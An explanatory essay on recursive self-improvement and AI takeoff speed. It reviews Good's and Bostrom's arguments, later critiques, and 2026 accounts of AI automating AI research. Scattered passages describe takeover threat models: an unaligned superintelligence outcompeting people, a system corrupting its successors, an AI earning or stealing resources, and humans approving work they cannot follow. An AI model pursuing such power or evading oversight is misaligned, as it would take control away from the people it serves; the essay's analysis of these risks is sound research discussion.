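# Controlling the speed of recursive self-improvement, and Bostrom's arguments on takeoff

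## What recursive self-improvement and takeoff speed mean

Recursive self-improvement is AI building better AI, which is then even better at building AI. This was a thought experiment for half a century, but by late 2026 the leading AI companies were using their own systems to do much of the programming and experimentation behind the next ones, and people inside those companies were arguing in public over whether to slow down. The speed of the process matters because people must test the systems, write laws and decide what to hand over. They can do much of this along the way if the process takes decades, but need to have done nearly all of it beforehand if it takes weeks.

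### Good's argument

The idea goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who worked with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) expected an "explosion" once people could set a machine to designing a better machine. Later writers quote the version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes any human being, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

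Good's argument implicitly depends on repetition. A first AI builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better than the last at everything, including AI research. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers restates the argument as this chain of generations and notes that people now often call the explosion "the singularity".

Good began the abstract of his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, quotes his prediction that the machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Many later writers omit that condition when they quote the passage. In 1959 Good had written that the outcome would be either utopia or the extermination of the human race, and he thought the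 important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

Good's argument is weakest where he says an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that machines could take over all of AI research without causing an explosion, if new ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short. Suppose machines do all the design, and each generation of AI takes a year to build the next. If the gains in capability are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, halving every time, capability levels off about 21% above where it began. If they are 10%, 20%, 40% and so on, growth keeps accelerating. Good's reasoning shows that machines could design better machines, which could then do the same. It doesn't show whether the gains would shrink or grow with each generation, and most of the disagreement about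 speed is over that.

An intelligence explosion usually means recursive self-improvement in which each round of gains speeds up the next, so that capability rises very quickly. Cunningham and colleagues define it more strictly, as capability going to infinity in a finite time. Some equations have this property, but hardly anyone expects it to happen literally.

### The loop in late 2026

People use "recursive self-improvement" in several senses. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says that AI has not reached that point. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), uses it for everything from people doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it, and includes cases where the gains soon fizzle out.

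The difference caused trouble at a meeting in October 2026, where a working group tried to list the conditions under which going ahead with recursive self-improvement would make sense. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) recalls in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that the members soon found they had to be clearer about what they meant. One question was whether the term applies when people still carry out some of the steps, which Conitzer remarks already seems true today. Another was whether it applies when AI does everything except supply the hardware and approve its proposals, which people still do. Approval might be a weak check in that case, since people who can no longer follow the work may let it continue because the AI argues that it is safe. Ord's wide sense is more useful for questions of speed, because progress can quicken a great deal while people are still involved.

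Even in the wide sense, recursive self-improvement requires more than a system that keeps getting better. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, separate an AI agent, a model that works through tasks with tools, from what they call the improver, the mechanism that proposes changes to the agent, tests them and keeps the ones that work. An agent can keep gaining skill while its improver stays the same, but the loop becomes recursive only when the improver gets better too. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, doubts that current systems have much of a "self" to improve in this way. Something has to signal which changes are for the better, and AI training has advanced most where a computer can check the answer, as it can with code. There is no such check for choosing a research question or abandoning a bad approach.

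Anthropic's essay gives the most detailed account of how employees and Claude divide the work. In engineering, employees supply a goal and Claude often finds the method. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude little more than access to the computing cluster. Claude tried one setting after another until it found the debugging flag that caused the crashes. Claude also runs experiments towards a target that someone else has set. In a test that Anthropic repeats with every new model, Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run faster. It rewrites the code, runs and times it, and tries again.

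Proposing ideas is the part of AI research that AI has taken on most recently. In one project, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and came up with the hypotheses and every experiment themselves. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. Anthropic says its employees are still better at choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. They also review code, and people still have to finance, build and power the data centres on which all of this work runs.

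It is hard to measure how much faster this makes research. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports OpenAI's claim that its agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do, but a day of an agent's work may not advance research as far as a day of a researcher's. Both companies intend to go further. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, describes a schedule on which the human role shrinks rapidly over two years, until people mainly read the results of experiments run by AI and review the reports it has written. But the schedule is a choice, and Cunningham and colleagues distinguish AI being able to do the research from AI actually doing it, since slow adoption or regulation could keep people doing research after AI could replace them.

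### Loops of different lengths

AI can contribute to its own improvement at many points. Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time from one system to the improved system it helps to build. In Ord's examples, this ranges from seconds to decades, with the design of new chips in between.

| What AI improves | How the gain returns to AI research | Rough time for one round |
|---|---|---|
| The software around a model: its instructions, tools and memory (the "scaffold" or "harness") | The same model does better on its next attempt | Seconds |
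| The training of the next model | A more capable or more efficient model takes over the work | Months |
| The design of chips | Factories make the chips, data centres install them, and later models train and run on them | Years |
| The machinery that makes chips, such as a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the light-based process that prints the finest circuits | New factories produce much better chips | Decades |

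The loops run at different speeds, so the top row alone doesn't show how fast the whole process would go. A model that keeps redesigning its own scaffold may find some improvements within minutes, but the model inside stays the same, and Ord expects such gains to run out quickly. Larger gains come from training a new model, which takes months of computation on a great many chips. The loops also affect one another, since better chips shorten training runs and a better model may help design better chips. Anyone forecasting a rapid takeoff therefore needs to specify which loops would drive it.

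### When takeoff begins and how fast it goes

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field of thought. Takeoff speed is how quickly this transition happens. People often confuse it with when takeoff starts.

Suppose AI reaches roughly human level in 2028 but superintelligence only in 2050. In this early, slow takeoff, people would have very little time before it began, but then 22 years to learn how human-level systems fail, pass laws, and amend the ones that work badly. Now suppose AI reaches human level only in 2060, and superintelligence six weeks later. This late, fast takeoff leaves ten more years before superintelligence, but people would have only six weeks of that time to learn from a human-level system. How soon someone expects advanced AI therefore need not determine how fast a takeoff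 they expect.

In practice, it is hard to say when takeoff starts. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but falls well short of them in judging which goals to pursue, so whether it is above or below human level depends on the task. AI's help with research can also bring the start forward, since progress may speed up before takeoff in the strict sense has begun. Takeoff may also never happen. Anthropic describes a possible future in which the trend flattens and today's abilities spread through the economy, though it thinks this unlikely.

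### Alignment and Bostrom's vocabulary

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims that people intend it to have. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues argue in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that an unaligned superintelligence would be dangerous more through indifference than malice. In their view, it would compete with people for resources its goals required, and people would be unable to stop it.

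Recursive self-improvement makes AI risks harder to manage, in ways that depend partly on its speed. Anthropic says the rare misalignment in present models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood. Ord adds that a single unaligned system could deliberately corrupt every system after it. He also worries that with larger jumps in capability between releases, society would lose the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems before facing much stronger ones.

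Nick Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher, directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from its founding in 2005 until it closed in 2024. Before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, writing about an intelligence explosion was mostly confined to scattered papers, edited collections and journalists' books. Brundage (2015) reviewed the book and found it markedly clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than that literature. The book also gave people on all sides common terms. Bostrom classified takeoffs as slow (decades or longer), moderate, or fast (days or even minutes), and treated the rate of improvement as the skilled effort going into a system ("optimization power") divided by the system's resistance to further improvement ("recalcitrance"). A "decisive strategic advantage" was a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Bostrom compared humanity's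 position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas, except that people get to make the first move. The practical problem was whether they could use that move to make an intelligence explosion survivable.

Arguments about speed tend to conflate three questions: how fast improvement would go if nobody interfered, whether people would use extra time to make the outcome safer, and whether anyone could enforce a limit on companies and governments that have reasons to break it. Someone may expect a takeoff of weeks, think every additional month valuable, and still oppose a pause because rivals would continue in secret. Anthropic's position is fairly close to this. It thinks that slowing down to gain time would probably be good if possible, but that a slowdown that simply let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe.

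## Bostrom's 2014 argument that takeoff would probably not be slow

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) argued that once a machine reached roughly human level, getting to superintelligence would probably take no more than a few years and might take only minutes. He claimed to know much less about when a machine would reach human level. Early in chapter 4, which is devoted to the argument, he wrote that a takeoff, if one happens, "will likely be explosive". By the end of the chapter, he claimed only that a fast or moderate takeoff looked more likely than a slow one, which he could not exclude. The weaker claim is fairer to test because he also admitted that it was unclear how hard it would be to improve a human-level system.

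### The three speeds

Bostrom defined takeoff as starting when a machine matches an ordinary adult who has the information and tools available in a developed country. It ends when the machine reaches what he called strong superintelligence, an ability vastly greater than that of all humanity combined. At the same rate of progress, takeoff therefore lasts longer by his definition than by one that ends when an AI far exceeds the best individual people.

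In a slow takeoff, lasting decades or centuries, people could try one approach after another, train experts, negotiate treaties and work out how to enforce them. Bostrom expected them to learn enough during the takeoff to make most of their earlier preparations obsolete.

A moderate takeoff lasts months or years. People could respond with the institutions they already had, but they would have little time to analyse the situation and not enough to build new political systems or surveillance regimes. Bostrom expected turmoil. For example, laid-off workers might protest until governments guaranteed an income, and small groups might gain unusual influence while everyone else was still adjusting. A project might also keep its progress secret, though a government that was already watching could take it over or shut it down.

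In a fast takeoff, lasting minutes, hours or days, it might be too late to act by the time anyone noticed anything unusual. The outcome would depend entirely on preparations already made. At the slower end of that range, someone might still manage a simple, planned action, which Bostrom compared to opening the briefcase that holds a president's nuclear codes.

Bostrom himself raised the objection that no change of this size has ever happened so quickly. The Agricultural Revolution took centuries to millennia and the Industrial Revolution took decades to centuries, so a takeoff of hours, or even of a few years, has no precedent "outside myth and religion". The closest example he could cite was a full-scale nuclear war, which could end the existing order within hours. Without a historical precedent, he had to argue from the mechanism of takeoff.

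### The equation and crossover

Bostrom put the mechanism in one line:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is design effort weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. If ten units of effort a month raise a system's intelligence by two units, its recalcitrance is five. Doubling the effort would then raise intelligence by four units a month, unless further gains had become harder. Bostrom didn't say how to measure any of the three quantities and called the expression merely qualitative. Many later models have the same basic form because, as Ord explains, they also make the rate at which capability rises depend on its current level.

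As a system improves, recalcitrance can rise because designers make the easy improvements first, or fall because one improvement makes others easier. Bostrom's example was a jigsaw puzzle, where the edges are easy and the middle is slow, but the last pieces go in quickly because so few places remain.

Optimization power comes from the system itself, from the project that is building it, and from the rest of the world, for instance through better chips. At first the system contributes very little. Crossover is the point when it starts to contribute more than everyone else combined. From then on, each gain in the system's ability also increases the effort going into its next improvement.

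Most organisations are far from this point. In *Superintelligence 6*, a commentary for an online reading group on the book, the researcher Katja Grace (2014) used Google as an example. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% quicker to use. If its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches, they save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast. Now suppose Google also fed its employees, drove them to work and organised their thoughts, and improved all these services by 10% at once. Its employees might then become nearly 10% more productive, and Google would have reached crossover. Grace found this hard to imagine even for Google.

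### Why further gains might be cheap

Bostrom first looked at ways of raising intelligence without machines and found the recalcitrance high. Better food does little for people who already eat enough. Parents who select embryos for intelligence have to wait for the children to grow up. Humanity puts enormous effort into making its organisations work better, but its total capacity grows by perhaps a couple of percent a year.

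Bostrom argued that machines could be different because reaching human level may require different work from going beyond it. The clearest case is whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run it as software. The first emulation might require a factory full of scanners, but once it was running, programmers could improve it by changing code and experiment with adding neurons to different regions.

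For AI that people design from scratch, Bostrom gave three reasons why progress might speed up around human level. First, a single missing insight might hold everything back. If everything else was ready when somebody found it, the AI could jump from below human level to far above it. Second, an AI might have both a set of specialised techniques and a general reasoner that was still too weak to beat them. Programmers could improve the reasoner for years without improving the whole system. Once the reasoner overtook the specialised techniques, the whole system would start improving as fast as the reasoner.

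The last reason came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk. The "village idiot" and Einstein are almost at the same point on a scale of intelligence that includes mice and chimpanzees, though people think of them as opposite extremes. An AI might therefore spend years passing the levels of mice and chimpanzees, while everyone thought of it as merely stupid, and then cross the whole human range in a month or so.

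These reasons are weaker than they first appear. The human range may be a short stretch of the scale, but an AI would cross it quickly only if it kept up its speed, which is the point in dispute. A participant in the discussion under Grace's post noticed that the weak general reasoner and the human-centred scale both explain how observers could mistake low recalcitrance for high. Only the missing insight gives a reason for recalcitrance to be low. The same participant objected that large projects rarely depend on one late insight, and that the story would fit any technology as well as it fits AI. Thorstad (2024) similarly objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that Bostrom describes the missing insight and the general reasoner as possibilities that would produce an explosion, but gives no evidence that they are likely.

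Bostrom gave more weight to overhangs, which are existing resources that an AI could suddenly absorb. As an example of what he called a content overhang, he imagined an AI that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at a computer's speed. It thinks faster and remembers more than an adult but knows far less, so its overall ability is roughly equal to an adult's. Within weeks it has mastered everything in the Library of Congress and is well ahead of any human, even though nobody has improved its algorithms.

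A hardware overhang would work similarly. Once the software exists, its owners can buy more computers to run more copies, or to run the same copy faster. A system that runs on one personal computer could be scaled up thousands of times for a million dollars. Bostrom thought that purchases might add several orders of magnitude of computing power, and chips designed for the purpose another one or two. He considered an overhang of unused algorithms less likely, though he said in an endnote that neural networks might have been one. Researchers had set them aside because they needed too much computing power, then returned to them when graphics chips made them cheap to run.

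### Why effort would rise

A fast takeoff doesn't require low recalcitrance. If effort grows quickly enough, intelligence can rise rapidly even as each further gain gets somewhat harder. Bostrom expected effort to grow in two phases, unless people took deliberate measures to prevent it.

Before crossover, the growth would come from people. A machine that had just reached human level would attract money and researchers, and its owners would buy more computing power. The increase would be largest if the machine was unexpected and a small project suddenly drew wide attention. After crossover, most of the growth would come from the machine itself.

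To find evidence on the first phase, Grace looked at the history of renewable energy, a case she picked before she knew how it would turn out. Government funding in rich countries jumped around 1980, after the oil crisis. She found surprisingly little connection between the funding and measures of technical progress, some of which followed almost straight lines. This was one quick look at one field, and optimization power means effort weighted by quality, which can grow more slowly than a budget. Still, it suggests that progress needn't surge when investment does.

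Grace also rewrote the argument as a chain of ten steps and singled out the fifth as the most controversial. For human-level AI to reach crossover within years, either the push before crossover must be strong enough to produce explosive growth, or crossover must lie close to human level. The book gives little reason to believe either. Many promising technologies attract more effort without the leading project ever contributing more to its own improvement than the rest of the world does. If crossover lies far above human level, the self-reinforcing phase might be decades away when takeoff begins.

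### Working the equation

The equation gives very different results depending on how recalcitrance changes. Suppose a system is past crossover and does all the work of improving itself, so that effort is proportional to its intelligence. Its intelligence starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 100% a year.

| As intelligence grows, recalcitrance... | After 6 months | After 9 months | After 11 months | Time to reach 1,000 |
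|---|---|---|---|---|
| rises in proportion | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.9 | 999 years |
| stays constant | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 6.9 years |
| falls in inverse proportion | 2.0 | 4.0 | 12 | just under 12 months |

With *t* in years, the three rows follow the formulas 1 + *t*, e^*t* and 1/(1 − *t*). In the top row, a system that has doubled its intelligence puts in twice the effort, but each further unit of intelligence takes twice as much effort, so it gains no more per month than before. In the middle row, the effort needed per unit stays the same, so doubling the effort doubles the gain and growth is exponential. In the bottom row, the system's effort doubles while the effort needed per unit halves, so the gain per month quadruples. This last formula reaches infinity at 12 months, though Bostrom expected physical limits to end such growth if nothing else did so earlier.

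After six months, the three systems are still at 1.5, 1.6 and 2.0. Measurements of intelligence are rough, so an observer at that point could easily fail to tell which path a system was on.

The duration of the growth depends as much on the starting rate as on the shape shown in the table, and the starting rate of 100% a year was arbitrary. At 100% a day, a system with constant recalcitrance would reach 1,000 in about a week. Bostrom could therefore expect a fast takeoff without relying on a fall in recalcitrance. He thought doubling times might be as short as seconds if the gains came from better algorithms or an overhang, and longer if they required new computers or factories.

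In Bostrom's own worked example, in a box at the end of the chapter, people contribute a constant amount of effort throughout. The system's capacity at first doubles every 18 months, roughly the historical pace of computing when software improvements are included. Each doubling adds more capacity than the last for the same effort, so recalcitrance must be falling in inverse proportion to capacity. At crossover, the system contributes as much effort as the people do. The next doubling takes only 7.5 months, and the two after that take 4.7 and 2.7 months. Capacity has grown a thousandfold shortly before the 18th month after crossover, when the formula reaches infinity. Bostrom offered the example only as an illustration, and claimed only that feedback after crossover tends to make a takeoff faster than it would otherwise have been.

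### From speed to power

Chapter 5 of the book connects the speed of takeoff to who ends up in control. Bostrom thought that a project with a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world, could use it to form a singleton, his term for a single decision-making agency at the global level. A singleton might be, for example, a democracy, a tyranny or an AI.

Whether one project completes the takeoff before others begin depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with that project's lead. If takeoff lasts a week and the leading project is three months ahead, it finishes before its rival starts. If takeoff lasts thirty years, several projects will go through it at the same time. To see what leads are realistic, Bostrom looked at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed. The gaps were about 49 months for the fission bomb, 36 for the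 fusion bomb, 4 for launching a satellite, 1 for human spaceflight, 4 for the intercontinental missile and 60 for missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads. All of these are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one.

A lead shorter than the takeoff can still be decisive if most of the growth comes late. In Bostrom's example, takeoff lasts a year, with nine months to crossover and three more to strong superintelligence, and the leading project is six months ahead of its rival. When the leader reaches strong superintelligence, the rival is still three months short of crossover.

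The table above shows the same effect when one project has a month's lead over another that follows the same path. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the leader is about 5% ahead at month 11, and its advantage is shrinking. If recalcitrance is constant, the leader stays 9% ahead. If recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, the leader is twice as capable at month 11 and three times as capable two weeks later. The argument that one project would pull far ahead therefore relies much more on falling recalcitrance than the argument for a fast takeoff does.

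Rivals might also catch up by copying. Bostrom noted that a thief could carry off an AI on a portable memory device. But a rival that had fallen too far behind might be unable to use what it copied, and an AI has no disgruntled employees for competitors to bribe. A project with a decisive advantage also might not use it. The United States may have had such an advantage for a few years after 1945. Instead of attacking, it proposed to hand control of nuclear technology to an international agency, and Stalin refused. Bostrom doubted that an AI would show the same restraint, since it might not share humans' reluctance to risk what they have for a chance of much more.

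### What the equation measures

Thorstad criticizes the history behind Bostrom's box, disputing its assumption of constant effort. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to sustain Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, rose eighteen-fold. Bostrom had conceded part of this in an endnote, writing that growing investment accounted for some of the progress in chips and that an 18-month doubling per unit of effort was plausible only if software gains were included.

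The correction weakens the argument less than it appears to, at least when measured in transistors. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million. Although the effort behind each doubling rose eighteen-fold, the effort behind each additional transistor therefore fell by a factor of more than 150,000. Recalcitrance in the equation is the effort needed for one additional unit, so it fell too. At that rate of decline, the model would still reach infinity, only somewhat later.

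Thorstad's other, more serious objection is that a chip with three million times as many transistors doesn't make a computer three million times as intelligent. He cites research by Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, where exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If those scores measure intelligence, each further unit of intelligence has required more computing power than the last. But chess ratings are logarithmic. Every further 400 points of advantage multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so linear growth in rating is exponential growth in the odds of winning. Whether recalcitrance has been rising or falling therefore depends on the unit of intelligence, which Bostrom doesn't specify in the book.

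Fodor (2018), in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, argues that this gap undermines the whole argument. On his reading, Bostrom uses "intelligence" in three senses: the ability to do most of the mental tasks that people do, a single quantity that can go up or down, and skill at prediction and planning. The case for a quick takeoff needs the first two at once. Good's inference that a machine better than people at all mental tasks would also be better at designing AI relies on the first sense. But for a machine's growth to speed itself up, intelligence must also be a single quantity whose increase leads to further increases. A collection of separate skills may have no such quantity, since each skill might need its own kind of improvement and all of them would have to stay in balance. A machine that scores high on some single scale, meanwhile, might be useless at building AI.

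One commenter on Fodor's essay replied that an AI could improve several abilities at once, and that a few underlying features might account for most human reasoning. Another answer draws on Bostrom's endnotes, where he wrote that he drew intelligence as a single line only for simplicity, and that skill at designing better AI matters most for the feedback. If the *I* in the equation stands for that skill alone, the feedback makes sense without a general measure of intelligence.

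This reply defends the equation but limits what can be concluded from it. An AI might become extraordinarily good at AI research while remaining ordinary at diplomacy or laboratory biology, and someone would have to show separately that the first ability leads to the others. Today's systems illustrate Fodor's worry. An AI like Claude, which is better at running experiments than at choosing goals, is beyond Einstein's end of the scale on some tasks and still short of an ordinary researcher on others, so it doesn't pass the village idiot and then Einstein in order.

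### Limits on prediction

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, avoids the problem of general intelligence by looking at prediction, which almost any intelligent activity requires. He models an AI as an ideal statistical reasoner, which starts with a degree of belief in each of several hypotheses (its "prior") and revises these beliefs as data arrive. It could become better at prediction in four ways:

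- It could calculate more accurately, but no calculation can be better than perfect.
- It could calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It could start from a better prior, but without new data it has no way of knowing which prior is better.
- It could get more informative data, but the data have to come from the outside world.

So an AI that only rewrites its own code will eventually run out of gains. Benthall adds that if recalcitrance grows in proportion to intelligence, the equation gives linear growth, not an explosion, as in the top row of the table.

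Benthall is wrong to say that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance. Bostrom wrote that the easiest improvements often come first, and he claimed that a fast takeoff could happen even if recalcitrance rose moderately. Benthall also identifies limits to improvement without establishing how far away they are. Perfect statistical reasoning takes far too much computation for most real problems, so practical systems use approximations, which may fall far short of the limit. Besides rewriting its code, the AI in Bostrom's story reads libraries and runs on newly bought computers, and these are the two sources of improvement that Benthall leaves open.

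Bostrom was still right to draw attention to data and hardware. If the large gains require them, the speed of a takeoff depends on how quickly an AI or its owners can get them. Since 2014, developers have indeed made their largest gains by training new models on more data with more chips.

### Whether the overhangs would still be there

Grace asked why an AI that could read at enormous speed would reach human level without already having read most of the internet, since learning to read better would involve a lot of reading. Likewise, if extra hardware is cheap and useful, the developers of a weaker AI would already have bought it. Exploiting these resources doesn't require human-level intelligence, so she expected developers to use them up on the way to human level. That would speed up the earlier progress and leave little for a sudden jump afterwards.

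One reader of her post suggested that a weaker AI might be unable to use the resources at all, for instance because it couldn't really read. The same reader acknowledged that this leaves the sudden appearance of reading ability to be explained, and that the overhang can't explain it. Another reply was that a human-level AI might earn or steal the money for more computers, which would matter a good deal to a few programmers in a basement but much less to a government-backed project.

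A third reply was that computers already exceed people in speed and memory, so an AI whose quality of thought matched a person's would be superhuman at once. That is plausible, but takeoff in Bostrom's sense begins when an AI equals a person *overall*, and an AI with these advantages would reach that point while its thinking was still worse than a person's. Its thinking could then take days or decades to improve.

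Today's models support Grace's point about content. Large language models were trained on a large part of the public internet years before they could contribute much to research, so the bright ten-year-old who has never seen a library is a poor description of them. Information that isn't on the internet, such as the results of experiments nobody has run, doesn't count as overhang because someone has to produce it first.

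The evidence on hardware is more mixed. Developers train the leading models on huge numbers of chips in purpose-built data centres, so nobody could run a thousand times as much hardware for another million dollars. Bostrom wrote that the first human-level machine might come from a large project with expensive supercomputers that would be hard to scale up, and gave this as one reason for not excluding a slow takeoff. But training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. When training ends, the same chips can run a great many copies at once, so a company that trained the first human-level AI researcher could immediately put many copies of it to work. This part of the hardware overhang remains, and a pause in training could add to it if chip factories kept running.

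It now looks less likely than it did in 2014 that AI will be held back by a single missing insight that is found late. Neural networks, the best example of a neglected idea that suddenly became practical, had their breakthrough while AI was still far below human level in most respects. Since then, progress has come from a long series of improvements and steadily larger training runs. There may be another such idea, but there is no particular reason to expect someone to find it just as AI reaches human level.

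Bostrom's prediction about effort has held up best. Money and talent moved into AI as it began to show promise, and AI systems now do some of the work themselves. But the increase came earlier than he described, while AI was still below human level in many ways, and competitors could see it happening. In his account, a surprise would turn a small project into the centre of attention. That has already happened, though to several large companies and over several years. They can still spend more, but a company that already commits billions of dollars to chips can't multiply its effort a thousandfold overnight.

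Effort would have to come from the AI systems to keep growing that fast, so it matters where crossover lies. Grace described crossover as the point where a project's inputs are mostly its own outputs. An AI company's inputs include research and code, which its models increasingly produce, but also chips, electricity, buildings and the money to pay for them, which come almost entirely from other people. By her definition, a company could hand all its research to AI and still be some way short of crossover.

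## The view that bottlenecks will keep self-improvement gradual

People who expect self-improvement to stay gradual point to inputs that AI can't supply for itself, including the time that experiments take. They accept that AI already speeds up AI research, but argue that as some parts of the work get faster, the parts that don't will limit the overall speed.

### Many small improvements

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two argued, in late 2008, over whether an AI could raise its own abilities very quickly, or "foom". Robin Hanson, an economist, began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has a set of tools that help to improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and plans to emerge only when it can undercut most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan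 had even a tiny chance of success. He argued that people have always used tools to improve other tools, but that these bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. He counted at most three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

The closest real case of self-improvement Hanson knew of was the work of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. Engelbart's team built a working hypertext system, and in 1968 it demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and email to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart was remarkably right about the tools. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and the tools never made it radically more productive, even at improving them. Hanson thought this was because a useful tool takes thousands of small insights as well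 as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason why a small team of AIs would be different.

Yudkowsky thought the important difference between projects was how quickly their output becomes an input to their next round of work. A better computer mouse saves an engineer some time without making the engineer cleverer, whereas a better AI can do the engineering better.

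Hanson's point about small insights fits the history of AI well, but the insights may not have to come from a large community of people. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that once AI reaches expert level at AI research, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if running costs are like today's. Such a company might have the equivalent of Hanson's community in its own data centre. The futurist Ramez Naam doubts that very large numbers of agents working in parallel would bring dramatic gains (*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, 2026). A million copies of one model may also have fewer different ideas than a million people.

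### Christiano's "slow" takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known case for the gradual view in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is very good at improving AI, someone will build one that is slightly worse at it. The slightly worse one will already be valuable, so developers will use it and make the improvements it finds. By the time the better one arrives, he expected, progress will already have sped up and fewer easy gains will be left. Grace similarly expected developers to use up Bostrom's overhangs on the way to human-level AI.

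Human evolution looks like a counterexample to this view. Chimpanzees and people have similar brains, yet only people built a civilisation, so a small improvement seems to have had an enormous effect. Christiano replied that chimpanzees are bad at building technology because evolution never selected for that ability. AI developers do select for useful abilities, so they are unlikely to miss an easy and enormous gain for long.

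Christiano's "slow" takeoff is still very fast by ordinary standards. He defined it as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At recent growth rates of about 3% a year, a doubling takes more than twenty years. Doubling in four years means growing by 19% a year, which no large economy has sustained, and in his scenario growth then becomes even faster. People would see AI transform the economy before superintelligence arrived, and would have a few years to react.

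The argument works better against a sudden jump than against an explosion. If recalcitrance in Bostrom's equation falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, every system has a slightly worse predecessor, yet intelligence triples between the ninth and the eleventh month. Anyone who claims that progress will stay gradual in the everyday sense also has to show that something holds it back.

### Friction in present-day research

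Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher, thinks friction will keep self-improvement gradual (*Lossy self-improvement*, 2026). He breaks recursive self-improvement into three assumptions: models can keep improving themselves, each improvement leads to a bigger one, and the process loses no efficiency as it runs. He expects models to become central to AI development, but he also expects friction to undermine all three assumptions, making progress closer to linear than exponential. He thinks that the more agents and chips a company puts on a problem, the more of their work is repetitive or wasted. He also borrows the "complexity brake" from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder.

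Lambert's first example of friction is that the research that AI can automate is too narrow. Agents can already run experiments to reduce a model's test loss, its error in predicting text it hasn't seen. But a lower loss doesn't always make a model more useful to people. He says over 90% of the difficulty in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a working assistant, is in getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things. The best researchers get many ideas to work together, which he thinks is a very different skill from optimising one number.

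The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees, arguing in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that improvements found on narrow measures often turn out to be general. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it also proved good at predicting text and generating images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems. One critic objected that most of the work is choosing a measure that AI can't cheat on. Patel answers that AI research already has good measures, such as the loss on unseen text. His examples show that narrow targets can produce broad gains, but in each case people chose the target and noticed that the result was useful elsewhere, which Lambert doubts AI can do.

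Naam puts a number on the friction. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong as it is now to sustain itself, let alone run away. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, sums up his reasons:

- OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process.
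- Each increase in AI capability buys a smaller speed-up than the last.
- Faster progress therefore takes exponentially more money and computing power.
- The rate of progress shows no sign of acceleration yet.

Naam's chart of the loop's strength refers to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose rough calculation puts the loop much closer to the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. In their model, acceleration sustains itself only if each additional point on the index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate that the increase has been around 9% per point since coding agents appeared, and think it has been rising. Over ten points, a 9% increase per point multiplies productivity by 2.4, while a 15% increase multiplies it by 4. Both Naam's calculation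 and theirs put the loop below the threshold today, but a gap of less than twofold could close far sooner than one of five- or tenfold.

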